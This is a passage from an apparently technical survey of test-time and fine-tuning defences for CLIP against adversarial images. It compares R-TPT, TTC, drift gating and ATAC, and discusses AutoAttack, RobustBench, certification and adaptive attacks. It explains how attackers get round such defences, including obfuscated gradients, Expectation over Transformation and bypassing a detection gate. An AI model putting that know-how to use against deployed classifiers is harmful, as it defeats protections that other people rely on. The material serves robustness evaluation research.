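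The gain over plain averaging divides in nearly the same way on a larger model, with most of it coming from weighted averaging. Malik, Naseer and Khan ran the comparison on the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, at 4/255. Plain averaging reached 55.1% robust accuracy, weighted averaging 61.6%, and full R-TPT 61.9%. The derivation above is sound, but dropping the KL term adds less than a percentage point, since the score with the term left in was 61.1%.

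Kim and Um think the KL term is worth restoring in a form that pulls each view towards a weighted average of the other views. The weights are high for views whose predictions are stable under small changes and whose embeddings lie close to the rest. Restoring the term in this form raised robust accuracy from 45.5% to 46.8% on ten datasets, which is also a small effect compared with that of the averaging.

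Averaging over many copies is also what makes R-TPT slow. On UCF101, Sheng and colleagues measured the following on an RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Views | Seconds per image | Rob. (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.58 | 41.0 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 40.8 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 40.0 |

Training a caption on four labelled images per class, starting from TeCoA weights, took 208 seconds. R-TPT takes that long to process about 360 images.

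Timings from different papers are hard to compare. Kim and Um processed Caltech101 images one at a time on an A100 and measured 0.43 seconds per image for plain CLIP and 1.67 for R-TPT. Their R-TPT time is almost three times the figure Sheng and colleagues give, even though the A100 is a faster card. The papers also differ on how many views R-TPT needs. Kim and Um found that cutting the views from 64 to 16 lowered its robust accuracy on Caltech101 from 79.8% to 69.3%, whereas the table above shows a drop of only one point. They used ResNet-50, while the UCF101 score in the table matches the one Sheng and colleagues report for ViT-B/32, so the different architectures may explain some of the gap.

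### Test-time counterattacks: pushing the image away

Xing, Zhao and Sebe's method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), makes one altered image instead of 64 and leaves the captions unchanged. It relies on what they call false stability: weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. They suggest that the attack has trapped the image in a small region around a wrong answer, and that weak noise does not move it out.

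TTC first adds random noise n, with each pixel value moving by at most 4/255, and measures the relative movement of the embedding f:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean, stops there and classifies the noisy version. If τ is lower, it looks for a perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

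This is the same PGD procedure, run by the defender. It needs no label because the only goal is to move away from the current embedding. TTC takes two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255, then combines the perturbations from all steps with exponentially increasing weights. With two steps, the starting noise gets 2% of the weight, the first step 12% and the second 87%.

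Across sixteen datasets, TTC raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Unoptimised random noise of the same size raised robust accuracy to only 3.9%. With TTC at 4/255, robust accuracy was 20.6% and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. TTC is also much faster than R-TPT. Kim and Um timed it at 0.49 seconds per image, compared with 0.43 seconds for plain CLIP on the same setup.

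Moving away from a wrong answer need not lead to the right one. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that TTC has no benign target to move towards and so distorts the image's real content. Their method blurs a copy of the image to remove fine detail, which attacks on CLIP mostly depend on. It then looks for a perturbation that moves the image's embedding towards that of the blurred copy and away from the original embedding.

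The worry is well founded for clean images, which contain no attack to counteract. When Malik, Naseer and Khan removed TTC's threshold on their ViT-L/14, TTC counterattacked every image and clean accuracy fell to 21.3%. With the threshold, clean accuracy was 61.7%, still below plain CLIP's 76.1%, because the weak-noise test wrongly selected more than a quarter of the clean images for counterattack.

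### Drift gating: intervening only where strong noise moves the image

Malik, Naseer and Khan propose a better test for when to intervene. They measured how far embeddings move, which they call drift, as the noise gets stronger. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones, as Xing, Zhao and Sebe had found, but under stronger noise they drift much further. The same reversal appears with uniform and Gaussian noise, and strong changes of colour or geometry also separate attacked images from clean ones.

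In their explanation, which extends the idea of a trap, a clean image lies in a broad region where neighbouring embeddings have similar meanings, so noise shifts it only locally. An attacked image lies in a narrow pocket, where weak noise leaves it inside but strong noise moves it far outside. FARE and DeltaCLIP, two models fine-tuned or trained on attacked images, show almost no difference in drift between clean and attacked images. This fits the explanation, since such training should remove the pockets, but it also makes the test useless for those models.

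The resulting gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 to a copy of the image, computes the distance between the embeddings of the copy and the original, and runs a defence only if that distance exceeds 0.85. Otherwise, plain CLIP classifies the original image. The gate requires one extra pass through the image encoder, and 90.3% of clean images do not trigger the defence.

Malik, Naseer and Khan added the gate to three defences and tested them on the eight datasets at 4/255. AOM moves an image's embedding towards, and past, the average embedding of noisy copies of that image. For R-TPT, the gate determines whether a TTC counterattack runs first.

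| Defence | Acc. without gate | Rob. without gate | Acc. with gate | Rob. with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 61.7 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| AOM | 53.9 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| R-TPT | 75.7 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 72.2 |

For TTC and AOM, the gate recovers most of the lost clean accuracy while reducing robust accuracy only slightly, if at all. The gain for R-TPT comes mainly from the added counterattack, and clean accuracy falls slightly. These figures may be a little optimistic because Malik, Naseer and Khan chose the noise strength and threshold using results on the same eight datasets. They report that nearby values work about as well elsewhere.

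They also tried a much cruder defence, adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image and letting plain CLIP classify the result. Robust accuracy rose from 0.01% to 60.5%, within two points of R-TPT, while clean accuracy fell to about 65.5%. Noise had seemed useless in earlier tests because they used too little of it. Together with R-TPT's ablation, this suggests that almost any strong enough disturbance will undo many of the perturbations computed on plain CLIP. A fairly simple defence can therefore score well under this protocol, so it is more informative to compare defences with plain noise or plain averaging than with undefended CLIP.

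The gate depends on the same fragility. Malik, Naseer and Khan defend their choice of attacker partly by arguing that the strong noise is used only to detect attacks, while the defence itself works on the original image. This is a weak reason, because an attacker who knew about the gate could add a loss term that keeps the embedding steady under strong noise. If that worked, the defence would never switch on.

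## The case for testing the worst attack on the whole system

A test with adversarial images computed on plain CLIP cannot show whether an attacker who knew about the drift gate could get past it. Many adversarial robustness researchers therefore consider such a test incomplete and think an evaluation should attack the whole system, including the defence, with the strongest attack anyone can devise.

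Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, which supports testing the worst attack on the whole system. Adversarial images computed on plain CLIP test only one perturbation each, and PGD optimized that perturbation to fool plain CLIP rather than the whole system.

The view also rests on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is easy to replace, but a method tends to leak, and replacing it means rebuilding the system. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, likewise assume an attacker who knows the model fully. The closest thing to a key in an image classifier is the set of random numbers that some defences draw at each prediction. The attacker knows how the defence draws them but can't foresee the result, so needs a perturbation that works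 for most draws.

### Defences that failed under closer testing

This view gained much of its influence from defences that looked robust until someone attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool the model.

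The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways this happens. Gradients are shattered when some step of the defence has no usable derivative. They are stochastic when the defence makes random choices, so each calculation gives a different answer. They can explode or vanish when the defence repeatedly feeds the output of one pass through a network into the next.

A defence that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to CLIP is a simple example of shattering. A tiny change in a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Measured robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. But an attacker with a budget of four levels per pixel can push half of all pixel values across a rounding boundary, which changes each of those rounded values by 16, four times the budget.

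An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when computing the prediction and ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defense makes random choices, the attacker usually averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and colleagues developed an attack for each of the three kinds of obfuscation.

After Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines for evaluating defences in 2019, adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence, became the accepted standard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers of all thirteen had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. They had to vary their strategy because no single one would have broken every defence.

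Developers also check their defences for five known symptoms of obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five and still score well because of obfuscation. They focus on defences that inject random noise, as several of the test-time defences for CLIP do.

### AutoAttack

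Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would work without expert tuning. They blamed many inflated robustness scores on ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and on the habit of running only one kind of attack. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings.

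1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70 of 100, then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
2. **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** uses a loss that does not fade when the model is very confident. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On EuroSAT these are all the wrong classes, and on Cars they are nine out of 195.
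3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It uses gradients too, but often works where they mislead PGD.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 predictions. It can therefore break models whose gradients are useless.

The second attack addresses a weakness of the PGD tests that most CLIP papers run. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and becomes exactly zero once the computer rounds that probability to 1. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. If CLIP multiplied its cosines by 10,000 instead of 100, the runner-up in the earlier diagram example would have a probability of about e⁻⁵⁴⁶, which a computer at standard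 precision stores as zero.

DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, logits being a model's scores before the softmax. In its basic form, with z(y) for the score of the true class,

DLR = −( z(y) − highest wrong score ) / ( highest score − third-highest score )

The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For the example in the diagram, the loss is −0.0546/0.0580, or −0.94, whatever the factor, and it becomes positive once a wrong class scores highest. Croce and Hein found one published model whose gradients were zero almost everywhere because of such a factor. Its robust accuracy was 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.2% under APGD with DLR.

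The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. APGD reduced it further, to 54.0% and 48.5%.

AutoAttack takes the worst result for each image because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Its score can therefore be lower than the score under the best single attack, but never higher. The table below gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255 or slightly less. Mądry and colleagues trained one model, and the other three are from later papers by Pang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang.

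| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |

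Every attack except DLR fails badly on at least one of these models. Averaging the four scores would give Pang and colleagues' model 31%, even though an attacker can break it on every image. An attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so the average is not a useful measure of robustness.

AutoAttack lowered the published score of 48 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They also ran nine tests on models that make random choices, averaging each gradient over 20 draws, and seven of those scores fell by more than 10 points.

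The ranking of the models also changed. Of the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published scores fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.5% and 26.9%. Both were then below the model of Mądry and colleagues, which lost only three points. Weak testing had therefore made worse defences look better, which is arguably more harmful than inflating every score by the same amount. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

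### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

- **Usable gradients.** The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This rules out the rounding defence above.
- **No random choices.** The same image must always get the same answer. Averaging gradients over random draws often works but isn't always enough, and the very definition of robust accuracy changes if answers vary between runs.
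- **No optimisation during prediction.** Computing a gradient through an optimiser is difficult or very expensive, and such defences usually need an attack with a hand-made loss.

The rules therefore exclude randomised defences and defences that optimise at prediction time. R-TPT breaks the last two conditions because it makes random copies of the image and then takes an optimiser step on the caption. TTC breaks the same two with its random noise and its counterattack. Neither could enter the leaderboard, and neither meets the conditions under which Croce and colleagues consider AutoAttack reliable.

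Croce and colleagues say that no standard test works well across the excluded defences, so exclusion does not show that a defence fails. They would lift the restrictions if such a test appeared, and they name test-time adaptation as a possible extension. The project's code page, RobustBench, has a stronger warning that defences which break the rules, except those with provable guarantees, often only hinder gradient-based attacks.

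AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions. Square Attack uses less information about the model than the gradient-based attacks do, so it should rarely succeed where they fail. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after they have run, the software prints a warning. Croce and colleagues added this check because of Xiao and colleagues' model. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved.

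*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench: 118 for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 75.3% robust accuracy, up from 66.6% for the 2021 leader. Activity on RobustBench seems to have slowed. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's count date from 2024, and in August 2025 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as 31 March 2025. None of the eight datasets in the suite has a RobustBench leaderboard, so researchers who want to apply the same standard to fine-grained images have to run the attacks themselves.

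### Attacking a fine-tuned CLIP directly

Adversarial fine-tuning suits this standard well. The finished model uses no randomness and runs no optimiser, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole system. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024), which introduced FARE, attacked each fine-tuned ViT-L/14 through its own weights.

They used ImageNet and thirteen other datasets, including every dataset in the suite except UCF101. The other six were CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL-10, PCAM and two variants of ImageNet. On each dataset they attacked 1,000 images at 2/255 and 4/255, using the first two components of AutoAttack with 100 steps per run. For PCAM they used only the cross-entropy attack, because the DLR loss needs more than two classes and PCAM has only two.

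Leaving out FAB and Square Attack probably made little difference. In Croce and Hein's tests of an ImageNet model trained on attacked images at 4/255, accuracy was 27.7% under the DLR attack alone and 27.6% under all four attacks. The limit of 1,000 images matters more, because it gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about ±3 points. At 4/255, the best FARE model beats the best TeCoA model by only half a point on average, which is too little to rank them with confidence.

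Clean accuracy is measured on all the test images, so the two scores come from different sets. On PCAM, one FARE model scores 50.0% clean and 50.2% under attack, which would be impossible for a deterministic model if both scores came from the same set.

Schlarmann and colleagues also show that the target of the attack matters. They put CLIP's encoder inside OpenFlamingo, a model that describes images in words, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match human ones (higher is better). Images attacked at 4/255 through the original encoder cut the original system's score from 79.7 to 1.1. The same images did no visible harm to a system with a FARE encoder, which scored 79.9. Images attacked through the FARE encoder itself cut that system's score to 22.8. Testing only with the first set of images would have made it seem that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

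### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has shown that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's correct answer. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the strictest form of the whole-system standard, because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain such guarantees for large networks. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. Suppose the correct class wins a share p of the votes. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case the correct class's share falls to

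Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The correct class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the guaranteed radius

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.64. A radius of 1.0 takes about 97.7% of the votes.

Distance here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so these budgets are not comparable with 4/255. Changing all 150,528 values of a CLIP input by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a guarantee at 1.0 covers changes of only up to about 0.66/255 per value.

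Plain CLIP classifies noisy images poorly. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) therefore used part of an image generator to clean each noisy copy of an image before CLIP classifies it. They adapted both the generator and CLIP using one synthetic picture per class, so the method needs no real training images. They tested it with ViT-B/32 on about 500 images from each dataset, including six of the eight in the suite. To certify an image, they classified 10,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. They also attacked the system with PGD-100, computing gradients through the cleaning step and averaging over 32 noise draws.

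| Dataset | Plain CLIP, clean | Certified, 0.5 | Under attack, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Under attack, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 71.3 | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| Pets | 85.7 | 60.8 | 68.6 | 46.5 | 59.6 |
| Cars | 52.7 | 28.4 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 27.0 |
| Flowers | 66.3 | 34.9 | 45.2 | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| DTD | 37.8 | 23.0 | 29.7 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| EuroSAT | 42.6 | 11.0 | 29.0 | 5.0 | 28.2 |

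The system's true robust accuracy should lie between the certified figure and the figure under attack, but only roughly, because the system votes over only 100 copies in the attack test. On Caltech101 at 1.0, the range is about eight points wide, which is narrow enough to be useful. On EuroSAT, it runs from 5.0% to 28.2%, and a stronger attack might lower the upper figure.

Certificates can also settle a ranking. On all six datasets and at both budgets, this system's certified accuracy exceeds a TeCoA-trained model's accuracy under attack. A better attack could only lower TeCoA's scores, so it could not reverse that order on the images tested, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates.

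Certification is slow. One image took about four minutes on a machine with four A100 graphics cards, or some 33 hours for 500 images. At that rate, the full suite's 33,546 test images would take about 93 days. Certificates may also be far too pessimistic, which is why Croce and colleagues leave them out of their measurements.

### What the standard costs

Attacking the whole system takes less computation than certifying it, but still a lot. AutoAttack needs at least 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 further predictions for an image that survives all its attacks, compared with 100 gradient computations for PGD-100. Its version for randomised models repeats each step 20 times, for a total of about 24,000 passes through the system. If each pass through R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds, as in Sheng and colleagues' timing, one surviving image would take nearly four hours. Croce and Hein themselves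 cut the test to 1,000 images for one slow randomised defence.

A larger budget would not make different teams' results comparable. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". If one team reports 40% accuracy for its defence under its own attack and another reports 30% under a different attack, the second defence may be weaker, or the second team may be better at attacking. Developers usually test their own defences, so a team that tests more honestly risks reporting a lower score.

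A weak attack on the whole system can also make a defence look much more robust than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an earlier attack on image-describing models with their own series of attacks. Against OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder at 2/255, the earlier attack reduced the caption score to 67.9, and theirs reduced it to 30.4. Theirs also took 40 minutes instead of about five hours, because it dropped each image once a quick attack had succeeded on it. In another experiment, they tried to make LLaVA, a similar model with the original CLIP encoder, produce a chosen sentence. At 2/255 they succeeded 59% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000, so the shorter attack made even an undefended model look partly robust.

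An attack designed for the defence may fool the system less often than one computed on plain CLIP, if the defence's gradients are misleading. Images from the plain CLIP attack are within the budget too, so they belong in a worst-case test. A careful evaluation would run both attacks and count an image as robust only if the system classifies it correctly under each.

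## Does it matter whether the attacker knows about the defence?

The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal for test-time defences of CLIP. Researchers have tested at least three of these defences first with adversarial images computed on plain CLIP and then with an attack aimed at the defence. The second attack removed 61% to 93% of the robust accuracy measured under the first. Earlier work on ordinary image classifiers found a similar pattern, although part of the drop there was unrelated to the attacker's knowledge.

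### Nine defences re-tested in 2022

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative calculation on every input. Some alter the image before classification, as TTC does for CLIP, and others adjust the model's parameters or internal activations. Most of the developers had relied on attack images computed on an undefended model. Croce and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw, and they looked for the strongest attack on each defence.

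The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows how much longer a prediction takes with the defence than without it.

| Defence | What it does to each input | Developers' score | Re-tested | Same model, no defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the features through a stabilising layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's internal activations | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
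| Hedge Defense | Perturbs the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | Perturbs the image to raise confidence in the current answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| SOAP | Perturbs the image until two altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Perturbs the image until a second network rates it as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
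| AID-Purifier | Does the same with a separately trained detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | Perturbs the image to restore its natural structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Closed-loop control was tested with a smaller perturbation budget, 2/255. Its 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues, who reran the original test. The developers had reported 50%.

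Every score fell. Five of the defences (SODEF, Hedge Defense, Anti-Adversary, AID-Purifier and contrastive reversal) run on models that were already robust. None of them improved on its base model, and four made it slightly worse. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness, like plain CLIP, so they are the closer precedent. Their scores fell to between 3.7% for SOAP and 33.7% for ADP, which is nearly half of ADP's original score. These results support discounting defence-unaware scores heavily, but they do not show that a test-time defence is always worthless.

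SODEF's accuracy dropped under an attack that used no knowledge of the defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the model already misclassifies that image. The base model was fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images generated from it were clean. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for SODEF on these images. They then raised the loss as far as they could on every image, still using only the base model, and measured 52.2%.

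AID-Purifier gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested against both kinds of attack on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it scored 56.0% under the defence-unaware attack, an apparent gain of 6.7 points over the base model, but the defence-aware attack turned this into a loss of 5.5 points. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 5.1. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the base model scored only 10.5% at 12/255, and AID-Purifier kept some of its gain. It scored 62.0% under the defence-unaware attack, 29.1% under the defence-aware attack, and 25.0% under a longer version of the defence-aware attack.

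### CLIP defences under both attacks

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) makes five flipped or rotated copies of the image and measures how each change moves the embedding. If the five movements point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and uses their average to correct the embedding. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) proposes MAC, an extension of TTC. MAC runs a counterattack on the image and on one altered copy, adjusts the strength of each counterattack to how corrupted that version seems, and averages the two sets of class scores.

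Su and Balogh attacked both ATAC and TTC directly, and Kim and Um attacked MAC. All the results below are for ViT-B/32.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Steps | Acc. (%) | Rob., attack on plain CLIP | Rob., attack on the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Pets | 4/255 | 10 | 64.7 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| TTC | Cars | 4/255 | 10 | 41.5 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| TTC | EuroSAT | 4/255 | 10 | 53.2 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
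| TTC | DTD | 4/255 | 10 | 35.7 | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| TTC | Average of six | 4/255 | 10 | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | Pets | 4/255 | 10 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 10.8 |
| ATAC | Cars | 4/255 | 10 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| ATAC | EuroSAT | 4/255 | 10 | 37.3 | 66.6 | 6.3 |
| ATAC | DTD | 4/255 | 10 | 38.5 | 76.1 | 3.3 |
| ATAC | Average of six | 4/255 | 10 | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 |
| MAC | Average of ten | 4/255 | 100 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 17.5 |

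The six datasets are the four listed plus CIFAR-100 and Caltech256. The set of ten adds SUN397 and Food101 to the eight-dataset suite. The averages for TTC and ATAC are calculated from the results on individual datasets, because the averages Su and Balogh print do not match the rows in their table.

ATAC has the largest drop, at 72 points. Its first robust accuracy score, 79.7%, was far above its clean accuracy of 57.3%, which already meant that a more damaging attack had to exist.

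Su and Balogh tried two attacks on each defence. Against ATAC, an attack designed to keep the correction from switching on left 24.6% robust accuracy. The other attack let the correction happen and targeted the final prediction, which left the 7.7% in the table. An attacker therefore doesn't have to evade a defence's detector if the response it triggers is easier to defeat. The same may be true of the drift gate that Malik, Naseer and Khan added to TTC.

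The defence-aware scores are less precise than the others. Those for TTC and ATAC are all multiples of 1/240, so Su and Balogh probably used 240 images per dataset, which leaves an error of several points on any one dataset. They also list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in this test, half its budget in the first, so a weaker defence may account for some of TTC's drop. Neither problem could explain a fall from 79.7% to 7.7%. More steps or a better attack might lower all three scores further.

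ATAC's remaining robust accuracy still compares well with that of models given light adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six datasets, Su and Balogh list robust accuracies of 6.8% for TeCoA and 7.6% for PMG-AFT, both fine-tuned on attacked images from TinyImageNet. Their clean accuracies are only 32.5% and 34.1%, compared with ATAC's 57.3%. The comparison somewhat favours ATAC, because fine-tuned models are easy to attack effectively, so their scores are less likely than ATAC's to fall further under stronger attacks.

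TTC also fails against stronger attacks that are not adapted to it. Nie and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255 on ViT-B/16 and measured accuracies between 0.0% and 0.6% on four groups of datasets. They evidently computed the adversarial images on plain CLIP, since FARE, a fine-tuned model, lost at most 4.5 points in any group. Their own defence kept 60.3% accuracy on the fine-grained group. However, their main tests vary the attack's strength and objective, not the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

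Kim and Um found AutoAttack less damaging than PGD. R-TPT scored 43.4% under AutoAttack and 37.5% under PGD-100, while TTC scored 8.4% and 6.8%. AutoAttack's default settings, which they used, probably explain this. Plain CLIP misclassifies 41% of their clean images, and AutoAttack leaves those images unaltered by default. Even a well-known attack can be a weak test when researchers pass its output to a different system.

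### Why a fair defence-aware test is hard

Averaging the gradient over a defence's random draws takes a lot of computation, because halving the noise in the average requires four times as many draws. For ADP, Croce and colleagues took ten attack steps and averaged 200 draws at each, or 2,000 gradient computations per image. They also attacked contrastive reversal with its random numbers fixed. Its robust accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 58.4% when the random numbers varied, so randomness contributed only about two points.

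Defences that run their own search cause a different difficulty. TTC, for example, turns an image x into φ(x) = x + δ\*(x), where δ\*(x) is the perturbation that the defender's search finds. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of δ\* with respect to the image. By the chain rule, the attacker needs

∇ₓ L(φ(x)) = (I + J)ᵀ · ∇L(φ(x))

The gradient on the right is no harder to compute than for plain CLIP. The difficult term is J, which describes how the result of the defender's search changes with the image. Because the search consists of gradient steps, J involves second derivatives of the image encoder. If each step keeps only the sign of the gradient, J carries almost no usable information.

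A common approximation drops J, treating the defender's perturbation as fixed while computing the gradient. Kim and Um did this for MAC. The approximation is reasonable when the perturbation hardly depends on small changes to the image, but Croce and colleagues warn that it can weaken as the search gets longer. MAC's search has only four steps, so the approximation may be adequate. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes a different approximation for TTC, shortening the search to a single step, but reports no scores for the resulting attack.

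Rough approximations of a defence's gradients have often been enough to attack it successfully. The developers of closed-loop control argued that gradients through their defence were too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues approximated them, and robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD attack, then to 5.6% with a better search.

The adaptive attack in the AID-Purifier paper lowered robust accuracy no further than adversarial images computed on the base model. Anti-Adversary, a more striking case, makes the model extremely confident in its existing prediction, which flattens the loss and leaves a direct attack with little gradient to follow. Its reported robust accuracy was 79.2%, but that evaluation left out images computed on the base model. Those images lower the figure to 63.7%, the same as the base model's. The label "adaptive" in a results table is therefore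 weak evidence that anyone tried hard to break the defence. An attack designed for a defence is faulty if it does less damage than one that ignores the defence.

### What secrecy is worth

A defence-unaware score answers a real question: how often does the system classify correctly when attackers target the public model and know nothing more? A deployer who also has the defence-aware score can combine the two. If a share a of attacks target ATAC itself, its expected robust accuracy on the six datasets is

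(1 − a) · 79.7 + a · 7.7

This gives 72.5% when one attack in ten is defence-aware, and 43.7% when half are. The calculation requires the second score, which many papers on CLIP defences leave out, and an estimate of a, which can change quickly once a successful attack circulates.

Secrecy does make attacks take more work. Croce and colleagues hope that a defender's extra computation could force the attacker to do even more. Su and Balogh similarly count it as an advantage of ATAC that attacking it takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC. But this is a small obstacle, since an attacker could still process all 33,546 test images of the eight-dataset suite in about six hours. The defender also has to do extra computation on every incoming image, whereas the attacker only has to spend computation on the images worth attacking.

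Most of the protection must then come from what the attacker doesn't know, and publishing a defence leaves little unknown. The TTC supplement outlines an attack on TTC, and *ATAC* includes pseudocode for attacks on both defences. A deployer can still conceal *which* published defence is running. A benchmark can't show how long that would stay secret, but some of Kim and Um's results show how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. They tested other systems on the images they had designed to defeat MAC. MTA, in the last row, combines the embeddings of many altered copies of an image.

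| System | Rob., images aimed at plain CLIP | Rob., images aimed at MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| MAC | 45.2 | 17.5 |
| R-TPT | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| MTA | 25.8 | 29.8 |

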